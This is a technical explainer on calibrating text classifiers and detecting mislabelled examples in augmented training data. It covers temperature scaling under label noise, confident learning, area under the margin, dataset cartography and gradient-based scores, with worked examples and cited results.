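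Augmented texts, especially garbled ones, can also differ a lot from the originals. An engineer who wants to read the scores on augmented texts as probabilities should therefore check a sample of those texts by hand too.

### How augmentation changes calibration

Augmentation can improve calibration. In *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Na and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa and BERT with four augmentation methods and tested them on unedited texts. The methods included synonym replacement, EDA (the set of four random edits) and AEDA, which only inserts punctuation at random positions.

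The fourth, MixUp, blends two training examples and their labels. Kim and colleagues used a version that mixes the lists of numbers representing the two texts inside the model. A blend of 70% of a positive review and 30% of a negative one has the label "70% positive, 30% negative".

The table shows ECE in percentage points on SST-2, the film-review sentences, averaged over five training runs. The full training set had about 7,000 sentences.

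| Method | RoBERTa, 10% of data | RoBERTa, all data | BERT, 10% of data | BERT, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 7.42 | 4.13 | 9.49 | 5.19 |
| Synonym replacement | 7.22 | 3.48 | 8.62 | 5.11 |
| Punctuation insertion | 6.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 | 7.23 |
| MixUp | 6.46 | 3.61 | 7.20 | 5.89 |
| EDA | 5.01 | 2.95 | 8.93 | 3.44 |

EDA gave the lowest error in three of the four columns, though it helped BERT only a little with a tenth of the data. It changed RoBERTa's accuracy only slightly, raising it from 91.2% to 91.6% with a tenth of the data and lowering it from 94.4% to 94.2% with all of it. On TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, MixUp did better than EDA for RoBERTa. Punctuation insertion was the least reliable method and sometimes made calibration worse.

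Kim and colleagues attribute the success of EDA and MixUp to the variety of the texts these methods produce. They measured distances between the representations of texts in RoBERTa's last attention layer. On SST-2, the EDA and MixUp examples were further from the original training sentences, and closer to the test sentences, than examples from the other two methods. They suggest that more varied training data covers more of the inputs the model will later receive.

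The evidence for this is fairly weak because it comes from only four methods. The distances also don't predict the whole order, since RoBERTa trained on all the data had a lower ECE with synonym replacement than with MixUp.

Wrong labels could partly explain why augmentation lowers ECE. If 5% of a group of very similar training texts have the wrong label, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the right class a probability of 95%. Random label errors can therefore reduce the confidence of an overconfident model. Label smoothing does this deliberately by setting the training target slightly below 100%. Kim and colleagues found that it lowered RoBERTa's ECE from 7.42 to 6.03 with a tenth of the data. Their experiments do not show how much of EDA's benefit comes from variety and how much from label errors, so a lower ECE after augmentation is not evidence that the new labels are right.

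### What wrong held-out labels do

So far the held-out labels have all been correct. Suppose instead that a share *r* of them is wrong, that there are two classes, and that the errors are random. Let *a* be the classifier's true accuracy. A prediction matches the recorded label in two cases:

- The prediction and the label are both right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *r*).
- The prediction and the label are both wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*r*. With only two classes, they must then be the same.

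The measured accuracy is the sum:

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = r + a(1-2r)$$

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a classifier with a true accuracy of 99% has a measured accuracy of only 94.1%. The gap between the two is largest where the classifier is most accurate.

| True accuracy | Measured with 5% wrong labels | Measured with 20% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 65.0% |
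| 90% | 86.0% | 74.0% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 79.4% |

If some held-out labels are wrong, a perfectly calibrated classifier will look overconfident, because the wrong labels lower its measured accuracy but not its confidence. Temperature scaling then lowers confidence scores that were already correct. Suppose the classifier is right on 97.1% of the texts to which it gives 97.1% confidence. If 5% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy on those texts is 92.4%, and a temperature of 1.4 would lower the confidence to match.

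Penso found that, for medical image classifiers, the chosen temperature rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. The next table shows the calibration error, in percentage points and computed with equal-sized groups, for models trained on correct labels when 20% of the held-out labels were wrong.

| Images | No scaling | Temperature from correct labels | Temperature from noisy labels | Temperature from noisy labels, corrected for noise |
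|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 2.4 |

Ordinary temperature scaling on the noisy labels left both classifiers worse calibrated than before. The last column uses a correction that comes from solving the formula above for the true accuracy. With two classes, it is:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - r}{1 - 2r}$$

The correction needs a good estimate of *r*. Penso knew the error rate in these tests. In another experiment, on chest X-rays with one very common class, a training method estimated the rates incorrectly. With 5% wrong labels, the corrected temperature then gave an error of 12.8 points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary temperature scaling.

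Collecting more labels of the same quality only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number, as Hanada and Futami explain. Having several people label each text reduces the bias but doesn't generally remove it. If three annotators each make independent errors on 10% of the texts, their majority vote is still wrong on 2.8%.

Hanada and Futami also tested a classifier of animals and vehicles on photographs with real annotation errors. Adjusting its scores to match the average of three people's labels lowered the ECE against those labels from 2.8 to 0.5 points, but worsened calibration against the dataset's reference labels.

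Noisy labels do less harm when the aim is only to choose the most accurate model. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) argues that a noisy held-out set is reliable for this. By the formula, if label errors are random and *r* is below one half, a model with higher true accuracy also has higher expected measured accuracy. Choosing by ECE is riskier. If two models are both right 99% of the time, one with 99% confidence and the other with 94%, 5% label noise makes the second look almost perfectly calibrated and the first look overconfident.

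All of this assumes that label errors and prediction errors are independent. People and models may find the same texts difficult, such as sarcastic reviews. If *c* is the share of texts on which both are wrong, the measured accuracy with two classes is *a* − *r* + 2*c*. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and 5% wrong labels, the result depends heavily on the overlap:

| Overlap between label errors and prediction errors | Measured accuracy |
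|---|---|
| None | 90.0% |
| As much as chance would produce | 90.5% |
| Complete | 100% |

An overconfident classifier can look calibrated if the evaluation texts overlap enough with the training texts. This is a particular danger with held-out augmented texts, because a model that has learned the augmentation program's errors is scored as correct when it repeats them.

### Language models used as classifiers

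Large language models can classify texts without training on labeled examples, but they don't always give a probability. Piccolo and colleagues tested several systems on ten datasets of social media texts in five languages, with joy, sadness, anger and fear as the classes. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model, answered in free text and gave no probabilities. The researchers also tested three "decision models", a type of system released in late 2026 that takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer.

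The decision models had an average ECE of 8.8 to 9.8 points, compared with 12.9 and 13.4 for two smaller models trained on each dataset. Temperature scaling reduced the error to between 3.7 and 4.7 points for the decision models and to 4.7 and 5.2 for the smaller models. The remaining differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The smaller models needed an average temperature of 2.8 because they were very overconfident, while one decision model, Strands Decider 2B, needed 0.8 because it was slightly underconfident.

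When a model returns no probabilities, users can ask it to state its confidence in words or numbers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested this on texts from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. The table shows the ECE of three models' stated confidence, in percentage points.

| Model | No rescaling | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
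|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 22.2 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.8 | 16.9 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 9.3 |

Every method helped, but a different one was best for each model. A user who has enough checked texts could try all three.

In-context classification means putting a few labeled examples in a model's prompt and having it classify a new text without further training. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) found in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* that adding examples usually raised accuracy but improved calibration only slightly.

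The examples in the prompt can also serve as a small held-out set. The model predicts each example's label from other examples in the prompt, and a program compares the predictions with the known labels. Dhar and colleagues used these comparisons to fit a temperature for each prompt. They also built CalibFormer, a small network that uses the comparisons to estimate how likely the model's next answer is to be right. They trained it once, on three language models and ten tasks, then applied it to other models and tasks.

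On four tasks with randomly chosen examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.2 points. The better of two ways of fitting a temperature reduced it to 6.7, and CalibFormer reduced it to 4.5. On three other models, with 5 to 15 examples per prompt, the average error was 11.1 points after isotonic regression and 5.4 after CalibFormer. Dhar and colleagues attribute isotonic regression's weak result to its need for more data.

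Rescaling could again increase the calibration error of a model that was already well calibrated. On one set of Amazon reviews, Qwen3.5-9B's error rose from 4.9 points to about 7 with temperature scaling and to 5.4 with CalibFormer.

Wrong labels in the prompt would probably mislead both methods, since both treat the examples' labels as correct. With only eight examples, one mistake makes 12.5% of the labels wrong.

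## Using low confidence to find wrong labels

The text "The film is good" is labeled negative, but a classifier that never trained on it gives that label a probability of only 2.9%. Checking the lowest-scoring texts first usually finds wrong labels much faster than checking texts at random, though a score this low does not prove that the label is wrong.

### The procedure

1. Put each parent text in a group with all its augmented copies, and divide the groups at random into parts of roughly equal size, called folds. Northcutt and colleagues use four.
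2. Train a classifier on three of the folds and score the texts in the fourth. Repeat with a new classifier for each fold, until every text has an out-of-sample score.
3. Compute each text's loss from the confidence in its given label, and sort the texts from the highest loss to the lowest.
4. Have people label the texts again from the top of the list, without showing them the recorded label or the prediction. Let them answer "unclear".
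5. Stop when a batch contains too few wrong labels to be worth the effort, and check a random sample of the remaining texts.

The random sample gives an estimate of how many wrong labels the ranking missed. If 5 of 200 sampled texts have wrong labels, the estimate is about 200 wrong labels among 8,000 unchecked texts, though the true number could plausibly be from 65 to 460.

Without grouping, a classifier would train on near-copies of the texts it scores. If each parent has 16 copies, the training data for scoring one copy would contain on average 12 of the other 16 versions, instead of none. A copy with an inherited wrong label would then probably land near the bottom of the list, which nobody checks.

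It also helps with errors that an edit introduces. A classifier trained on a dozen versions of "The film is not good", all labeled negative, may also label the nearly identical "The film is good" negative.

In *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025) trained BERT on IMDB reviews and on web search snippets after changing some of the labels, then ranked the training texts by the model's confidence in the given label. The ranking worked well when the wrong labels were scattered at random, but less well when they were concentrated in tight clusters of similar texts. This is only indirect evidence about grouped folds, because the scores were in-sample and the texts were not augmented copies.

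Grouping does not help with a mistake that the augmentation program makes in many unrelated texts. One solution is to train the scoring classifiers only on original texts from the other folds, which keeps the program's errors out of their training data but not the annotators' errors.

Grouped scores can also suggest where an error came from. If a parent and all its copies have a high loss, the parent's label may be wrong, and checking it could settle the label for all 17 texts. If only one copy has a high loss, the edit is more likely to be the cause.

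### Loss and confident learning on a small example

Loss puts the texts in order but does not say where to stop. Confident learning takes a cut-off from the scores themselves. For each class *j*, it averages the confidence in the given label over the *n*<sub>j</sub> texts that have that label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i = j} p_j(x_i)$$

If any classes have a probability of at least *t*<sub>j</sub> for a text, the method then picks the most probable of them. It flags the text if that class differs from the recorded label.

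The scores below are invented. Two of the eight labels are wrong, both because of edits.

| Text | Recorded label | Confidence in the label | Loss | Flagged by confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | Negative (wrong) | 2.9% | 3.53 | Yes |
| The film is fishy | Positive (wrong) | 20% | 1.61 | Yes |
| Slow at first, but it grew on me | Positive | 45% | 0.80 | No |
| The film is not good | Negative | 70% | 0.36 | No |
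| I wanted my money back | Negative | 90% | 0.11 | No |
| Clever, warm and funny | Positive | 96% | 0.04 | No |
| Slow and dull | Negative | 97% | 0.03 | No |
| A delight from start to finish | Positive | 98% | 0.02 | No |

The average confidence is about 65% for both classes. "The film is fishy" has an 80% probability of being negative, which is above the threshold, so confident learning flags it. "Slow at first, but it grew on me" has only a 55% probability of being negative, so confident learning doesn't flag it. A simpler rule that flags every text whose predicted class differs from its label would have flagged it by mistake.

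Confident learning also estimates the number of wrong labels. Among the four texts labeled positive, it counts two as positive and one as negative, and leaves out "Slow at first" because neither class's probability reaches its threshold. Scaling these counts up to four texts gives 1.3 wrong labels. The four texts labeled negative add 1, so the estimate is 2.3 wrong labels out of eight.

Separate thresholds are useful when a classifier is more confident about some classes than others. If its average confidence in positive labels is 60%, a text needs only 60% confidence to count as positive. But Northcutt and colleagues derive the method by assuming that the chance of a wrong label depends only on a text's true class, and with automatic edits it depends on the text itself.

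### Scores recorded during training

The area under the margin (AUM) is the average logit margin of the recorded label *y* over *T* passes through the training data:

$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{(t)}(x)\Bigr)$$

Pleiss and colleagues give the example of a bird picture labeled "dog". Training on that picture pushes the network towards "dog", while training on correctly labeled birds pushes it towards "bird". The margin stays low or negative until the network memorizes the wrong label.

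*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses the same training run but works with probabilities. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the confidence in the given label over all passes, and calls the standard deviation "variability". Texts with low variability are "easy to learn" if their mean confidence is high and "hard to learn" if it is low. Hard-to-learn texts may have wrong labels. Texts with high variability are "ambiguous".

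Here are invented margins for two texts over four passes:

| Text and recorded label | Margins | AUM | Mean confidence in the label | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good (negative, wrong) | −2.5, −2.0, −0.5, 1.5 | −0.9 | 35% | 29 points |
| Slow at first, but it grew on me (positive) | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 21 points |

After the fourth pass, both texts have a low loss, 0.20 and 0.08, so the final loss barely separates them. The averages still do.

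Flagging every example with an AUM below zero can flag many correct labels. On one set of photographs with 100 classes and 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had a negative AUM. Pleiss and colleagues therefore add a made-up class and move some training examples into it. This makes the labels of those examples wrong, so their AUMs show the values that wrong labels tend to produce. The method flags any other example whose AUM is at or below the 99th percentile of AUMs in the made-up class. A second run moves different examples into that class, so the method can also check those moved in the first run.

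If there are *c* real classes, the method moves one in every *c* + 1 training examples into the made-up class. In a two-class review dataset that is a third of the texts, a large loss for a small training set. The method also stops training before the network memorises difficult examples. Pleiss and colleagues tested it only on images.

AUM and cartography need fewer training runs than four-fold scoring, but both score examples the model was trained on. Grouping copies with their parent therefore cannot keep inherited label errors from distorting the scores.

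### What people found at the top of the list

Artificial label errors make detectors look better than they are, so tests on real ones are more informative. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, fine-tuned DeBERTa on IMDB's training reviews and ranked the dataset's 25,000 test reviews by loss. Confident learning had flagged 1,310 of the test reviews, so they took the 1,310 with the highest loss for comparison. They also tried averaging three fine-tuned models' probabilities before computing the loss.

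Five crowd workers read each review and judged it positive, negative, neutral or off-topic.

| Workers' verdict | Confident learning | Loss, one model | Loss, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three agreed on a different label | 183 | 323 | 328 |
| No label had a majority | 358 | 573 | 581 |
| At least three agreed with the recorded label | 769 | 414 | 401 |

Chong and colleagues count the first two rows as label errors. By that definition, 68% of the reviews on the single model's list were errors, compared with 41% on confident learning's list. If only the first row counts, the figures are 25% and 14%.

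They summarise each ranking by its area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of checked reviews whose labels are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels found so far. The area was 0.58 for the single model's loss and 0.24 for confident learning. Nobody checked the other reviews, so they assumed that 5% of all the labels were wrong and cut the curve off after 1,310 reviews. The areas are therefore mainly useful for comparing the two rankings.

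This comparison changed the model as well as the score, because the confident learning list came from fastText, a much simpler classifier based on word vectors. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the three DeBERTa models, it flagged 316 reviews, almost all the same as the 316 with the highest loss. Each list contained 168 reviews with an agreed different label, 108 with no majority and 40 with correct labels, so most of the gain must have come from the better model. In a separate test of 13 language models on tagging parts of speech in tweets, models with a lower loss on the task were also better at finding wrong labels.

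The list gets worse quickly. In the same counts, workers agreed on a different label for 53% of the top 316 reviews, but for only 16% of the next 994.

The gain was smaller on Amazon reviews, where the area rose from 0.31 to 0.39. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, the area rose from 0.17 to 0.54. The SNLI errors were labels from individual annotators who disagreed with the final label.

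The workers' verdicts are uncertain. Chong and colleagues found that workers in an earlier check by Northcutt and colleagues spent an average of only five seconds per task. They added a qualification test and control questions, and agreement between workers rose from 0.13 to 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts who relabeled 100 of the reviews agreed with the new verdicts on 72. On 17 others, the workers had accepted a label that the experts found wrong or unclear, so the lists may contain more errors than the table suggests.

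Chong and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance between the losses of wrong labels and those of right ones, shown in the table. This is roughly how far one set of losses would have to move to match the other. A larger distance makes wrong labels easier to pick out.

| Source of the wrong labels | Tweets | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Random changes that depend on the class | 5.23 | 4.91 |
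| Individual annotators who disagreed with the final label | 3.44–4.02 | – |
| Majority votes of crowd workers that differed from experts' labels | 2.33 | – |
| Real errors confirmed by workers | – | 2.67 |

Human errors had lower losses than artificial ones, and their losses overlapped much more with those of correct labels. The IMDB figure probably understates the overlap, because workers looked only at reviews that a detector had already flagged and so never saw real errors with a low loss.

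Errors from automatic edits could fall anywhere in this range. "The film is good" labeled negative is an obvious mistake and should have a high loss. A review whose praise is weakened by a few bad synonyms is more like the cases on which people disagree.

### Calibrating before ranking

Ranking examples by loss uses only the order of the scores, so calibration affects the ranking only if it changes that order. With two classes and one model, temperature scaling leaves the order unchanged, but Platt scaling can change it by shifting all the probabilities towards one class.

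A spam filter that is too reluctant to predict spam might give a message labeled "spam" a 27% chance of being spam and a message labeled "legitimate" a 31% chance of being legitimate. The "spam" label then looks more likely to be wrong. Adding 0.7 to every logit margin for spam changes the confidences in the given labels to 43% and 18%, so the "legitimate" label now looks more likely to be wrong.

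Chibane and colleagues tested this on 19 tabular and text datasets whose training labels came from automatic rules. They used linear classifiers, with word frequencies as the input for texts, and four detectors:

- AUM, computed from probabilities rather than logits so that calibration could affect it.
- The in-sample loss of a fully trained model.
- The average out-of-sample confidence in the given label over many models.
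- The share of those models that predict the given label.

For each detector, they removed the most suspicious examples, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on correctly labeled test data. They tried removing 10% to 90% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and chose the best share using correctly labeled validation data. Calibrating the models first, with either Platt scaling or isotonic regression, significantly improved the final classifier for all four detectors. A competing method, which adjusts the scores so that every class has the same average, had little or no effect.

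Without calibration, the detectors removed examples from rare classes faster than examples overall. Calibration made the two rates about equal. In a set of text messages of which 90% were legitimate, the five messages that uncalibrated AUM ranked most suspicious were all labeled spam, three of them correctly. After calibration, the top five also included spam messages that the rules had labeled legitimate.

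Calibration began to help with a few dozen held-out labeled examples, and more than about 100 added little. Wrong labels in the calibration set mattered more than its size. When the calibration labels came from the same faulty rules as the training labels, the final classifiers were about as good as without calibration. This comparison shows only that a noisy calibration set did no significant harm, although Chibane and colleagues call calibration consistently beneficial. Checking a hundred labels by hand would be more worthwhile than generating thousands automatically.

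These results measure how useful the remaining data is, not how many wrong labels each detector found. A detector could do well by keeping enough examples of the rare classes. The experiments also do not show how much calibration would help fine-tuned language models, which produce better rankings even before calibration.

### Confident learning compared with dataset cartography

In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) compared the two methods on three Russian datasets, using a Russian version of BERT. They scored the texts using four-fold cross-validation for confident learning and ten training passes for cartography. They then removed the flagged texts and trained again. As a control, they removed the same number of texts at random.

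The table shows the change in average F1 compared with training on all the data, and the difference from random removal.

| Dataset | Training texts | Method | Flagged | Change from all data | Difference from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | Confident learning | 3.8% | −0.003 | −0.001 |
| | | Cartography | 9.3% | −0.009 | +0.002 |
| Acceptability of sentences | 8,524 | Confident learning | 18.4% | −0.037 | +0.017 |
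| | | Cartography | 14.5% | −0.020 | +0.014 |
| Entailment | 2,337 | Confident learning | 35.5% | +0.013 | +0.135 |
| | | Cartography | 11.0% | 0.000 | +0.059 |

Filtering improved on the full data only once, by 0.013 F1, when confident learning removed over a third of the entailment pairs. Shevchenko and Bruches take this as evidence that many of those labels were wrong. But each result comes from a single training run, and removing a random 11% of the entailment pairs lowered F1 by 0.059. Such a surprisingly large drop suggests that results on this small dataset vary a lot from run to run, so the gain could easily be chance.

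They did not check any flagged texts by hand. The classifiers that scored the entailment pairs had each trained on only about 1,750 examples, so many of the 829 flags may reflect weak models. On the acceptability dataset, 82% of confident learning's flags and 94% of cartography's were in the rarer class, "unacceptable". Perhaps annotators made most of their mistakes there, but Chibane and colleagues found the same pattern with uncalibrated models. Removing the flagged sentences lowered F1 with both methods.

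A larger comparison seems to count against confident learning. In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues added artificial label errors to image, text, tabular and time-series datasets, and confident learning was the worst of four detectors at finding them. With random label errors in IMDB reviews, it scored 58.4 out of 100, compared with 75.6 for AUM and 78.5 for SimiFeat, which compares each text's label with those of its nearest neighbours.

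The score, a weighted F1 averaged over noise levels of 2%, 10% and 40%, gives most of its weight to correctly labeled texts. A detector that flagged nothing would score about 75.8, slightly more than AUM. The result suggests that confident learning flagged many correctly labeled texts, but it gives little evidence about whether the method ranked wrong labels near the top, which is what matters to someone who will check the list by hand.

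### Hard texts with correct labels

A flag can mean that the label is wrong, that the text is ambiguous, or that the classifier can't classify it correctly. "I laughed exactly once, at the exit sign" is clearly negative, but a classifier that relies on the word "laughed" might give the negative label a low probability.

To test how often flagged examples are really mislabelled, Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which a model must choose the right word for a blank. They then trained a simple detector to recognise the changed examples by their average confidence. It separated changed from unchanged examples perfectly, but the test was easy because they had changed only the labels of examples that the original model had learned easily.

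They then applied the detector to the original labels of WinoGrande and SNLI. Two of the researchers relabeled a sample without seeing the original labels or which examples the detector had flagged. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, the figures were 76% and 4%. The flags were therefore informative, but about a third of the flagged examples in WinoGrande and a quarter in SNLI had nothing wrong with them. The WinoGrande figure is doubtful because the paper reports a sample of 50 flagged examples, although the detector had flagged only 31.

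Ambiguous texts are common among the flagged examples because classifiers and people tend to be unsure about the same texts. Five annotators labeled each example in SNLI's development set, and they usually agreed when the model's average confidence in the majority label was high but often disagreed when it was low. Likewise, on Chong and colleagues' single-model list, 573 reviews had no majority verdict and 323 had an agreed correction. Forcing checkers to choose a class for such texts would replace one debatable label with another.

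Hard texts can also be the most useful ones to train on. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande. Training on the third with the lowest average confidence gave 77.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third and 79.7% for the whole dataset. On a test set from another source, the low-confidence third did slightly better than the whole dataset, 87.2% against 86.0%. WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels carefully, so most texts in that third were probably hard rather than mislabeled. In a carelessly augmented dataset, the lowest-confidence third could consist largely of damaged copies.

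Training dynamics may help to distinguish wrong labels from unusual but correctly labeled examples. Pleiss and colleagues show that the margin of an unusual picture of a dog rises as the network learns from pictures of other dogs, whereas the margin of a bird labeled "dog" stays negative for most of training. For augmented texts, the loss on the original text is another useful clue. If "I laughed exactly once, at the exit sign" and all its paraphrases have a high loss, the label may be correct and the classifier may be misclassifying the joke, so someone has to read the review to find out.

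## Why a model can be confident in a wrong label

High confidence in the given label does not guarantee that the label is correct. The texts at the bottom of the ranked list can include wrong labels for three reasons:

- The model has memorised the labels.
- The errors follow a pattern in the texts, and the model has learned the pattern as if it were true.
- The labeller and the model were misled by the same cue, such as a strong word inside a negated phrase.

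Out-of-sample scoring largely solves the problem of memorised labels, but it does little about learned patterns and shared cues.

### How much high confidence tells us

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and that a model trained on all 1,000 is highly confident in 900 of the right labels and 30 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the confident labels lowers the share that are wrong only from 5% to 3.2% (30 of 930). If out-of-sample scoring, in which a model scores only examples it did not train on, leaves just 5 wrong labels among the confident ones, the share falls to about 0.6% (5 of 905).

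In general, let *r* be the share of all labels that are wrong, *a* the share of right labels that get high confidence, and *b* the share of wrong labels that do. Then:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident}) = \frac{rb}{rb + (1-r)a}$$

In the example, *a* is about 95%, and out-of-sample scoring lowers *b* from 60% to 10%. The formula does not include the confidence value. If a model assigns 99.9% confidence to every label, right or wrong, *a* equals *b*, and 5% of its confident labels are wrong. The starting error rate also matters. If 20% of the labels were wrong, the same values of *a* and *b* would mean that 13.7% of confident labels were wrong in-sample and 2.6% out-of-sample.

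Most of the gain can disappear if the model learns a pattern in the wrong labels. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors come from one faulty rule, and the model is confident in all 20 even when they are held out of training. If it is also confident in 10% of the other 30, then 23 of its 923 confident labels are wrong, or 2.5%.

### Memorised labels

A network usually learns what many examples have in common before it learns the exceptions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a language model trained on addition problems, some of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000 of training, the model correctly answered nearly all the problems with wrong labels, although it had never seen their correct answers. It memorised the wrong answers only later.

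Text classifiers behave similarly when the noise is random. Garg, Ramakrishnan and Thumbe (2021), in *Towards Robustness to Label Noise in Text Classification via Noise Modeling*, trained a recurrent network to sort questions by type, with 40% of the labels changed at random. The loss started high for every question, then fell faster for those with correct labels, so the correctly and wrongly labeled questions formed two clusters. By the end of training, the loss was low for both, and accuracy on correctly labeled test questions had fallen from a peak of 79.6% to 54.8%.

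*Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues, 2022) measured how much accuracy BERT loses on IMDB reviews with random label noise. The study compared training until the loss stopped falling with keeping the version that did best on held-out reviews, whose labels were just as noisy. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled test reviews.

| Wrong training labels | Best version kept | Trained to the end |
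|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 92.1% | 86.3% |
| 40% | 85.9% | 65.1% |
| 45% | 80.1% | 59.0% |

Choosing when to stop training may not require much precision. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa largely ignore random label errors during a long middle phase of training, probably because of their pretraining. But an engineer who receives a finished model often has no earlier version to go back to.

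### Finding memorised labels in a finished model

Li and colleagues looked for a score that still works when only the final model and its training data are available. Their score uses gradients. The gradient of a text's loss has one number for each parameter of the network, which shows how strongly and in which direction a small change in that parameter would change the loss. The method has five steps:

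1. Compute the gradient for each training text with its recorded label, using only certain layers in the last four blocks of the network.
2. Ignore the signs and divide every number by their total. The result, called the gradient allocation, shows how the desired change is spread over the parameters but not how large it is.
3. Average the allocations of all texts with the same recorded label, to get a typical allocation for each class.
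4. Measure how much more a text's allocation resembles the average for its own label than the average for the closest other class. This difference is the allocation margin.
5. Give the text the closest other class as its label, and compute a new allocation and margin. If the new margin is larger, flag the original label as wrong.

The allocation depends on both the text and the label. "The film is good" activates the network much as other praise does, but labeling it "negative" leads to the kind of changes that a negative review would produce, so its allocation fits neither class well. Changing the label to "positive" should make its allocation resemble those of other positive texts.

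Memorising a label shrinks the gradient. For a label *y* with probability *p*<sub>y</sub>, the gradient of the loss is:

$$\nabla \ell(y) = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla\varphi_y$$

With two classes, φ<sub>y</sub> is the logit margin of the label. With more than two, it is the label's logit minus a weighted average of the others. When the confidence in the wrong label of "The film is good" rises from 2.9% to 97.1%, the factor 1 − *p*<sub>y</sub> falls from 0.971 to 0.029. Suppose the gradients for three parameters had sizes 6, 3 and 1 before this change. If nothing else changed, the sizes would fall to about 0.18, 0.09 and 0.03, but their shares would still be 60%, 30% and 10%, so the division in step 2 removes the shrinkage.

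This argument covers only the size of the gradient. Training also changes the network, and therefore the pattern of the gradient, so experiments are needed to test whether enough of the signal survives.

Li and colleagues tested nine combinations of text model and dataset, with five training runs each. The AG News labels came from people, and 37.8% were wrong. The other datasets, SST-2 (film-review sentences), QQP (pairs of questions that may mean the same thing) and MNLI (entailment), had random noise in 40% of their labels. The table shows the AUC for separating wrong labels from right ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

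| Model | Dataset | Loss | Gradient allocation | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | AG News | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| | SST-2 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| | QQP | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| | MNLI | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| DeBERTa | AG News | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| | SST-2 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| | QQP | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| | MNLI | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AG News | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

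The gradient-allocation score had a mean AUC of 0.723. The other scores that use only the final model were the loss, two measures of gradient size, a comparison with the ten nearest neighbours, and a margin based on the model's final representation of each text. Their means ranged from 0.53 to 0.58. TracIn, which adds up squared gradient sizes over several saved versions of the model, averaged 0.760, but its difference from 0.723 could be due to chance.

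The score's AUC of 0.723 on text is only moderate, compared with an average of 0.949 on images. It also missed most of the wrong labels in text. In eight of the nine settings, it flagged between 1% and 12% of the texts on average, although nearly 40% had wrong labels. An unflagged label in a finished text model's training data could easily be wrong.

### Why earlier versions work better

If the engineer has saved an earlier version of the model, a simple score such as the loss may be enough to find wrong labels. On photographs with human labels, about 40% of which were wrong, the loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two passes through the data and 0.76 after forty. After two passes, the network has memorised few of the wrong labels, so most of them still have a high loss. The gradient-allocation score had an AUC of 0.99 after two passes and 0.97 after forty.

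Li and colleagues also removed the flagged images from each finished model's training set and trained again. Test accuracy rose in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain was from 48.1% to 94.7%, on images with random noise in 60% of the labels. On images labeled by people, where only 9% of the labels were wrong, the same type of model improved from 94.6% to 96.3%. Removing the same number of images at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points, so the gains depended on which images were removed. Li and colleagues did not repeat this test on text, where the gains would probably be smaller because detection was weaker.

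### Learned error patterns

A model trained on noisy labels estimates how likely each label is to be recorded, which can differ from how likely it is to be correct. Zhang and Sugiyama (2021), in *Approximating Instance-Dependent Noise via Instance-Confidence Embedding*, express the relationship for a text *x* as:

$$P(\text{recorded } k \mid x) = \sum_c P(\text{recorded } k \mid \text{true } c, x)\,P(\text{true } c \mid x)$$

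If every text in a two-class dataset has an obvious correct class and a random 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that fits the label probabilities perfectly assigns 80% probability to each text's correct class. If the wrong labels instead come from a faulty rule that mislabels every text in one recognisable fifth of the dataset, a perfectly fitted model assigns 100% probability to the wrong class for those texts. It is still perfectly calibrated against the recorded labels, even on held-out texts, because their labels follow the same rule.

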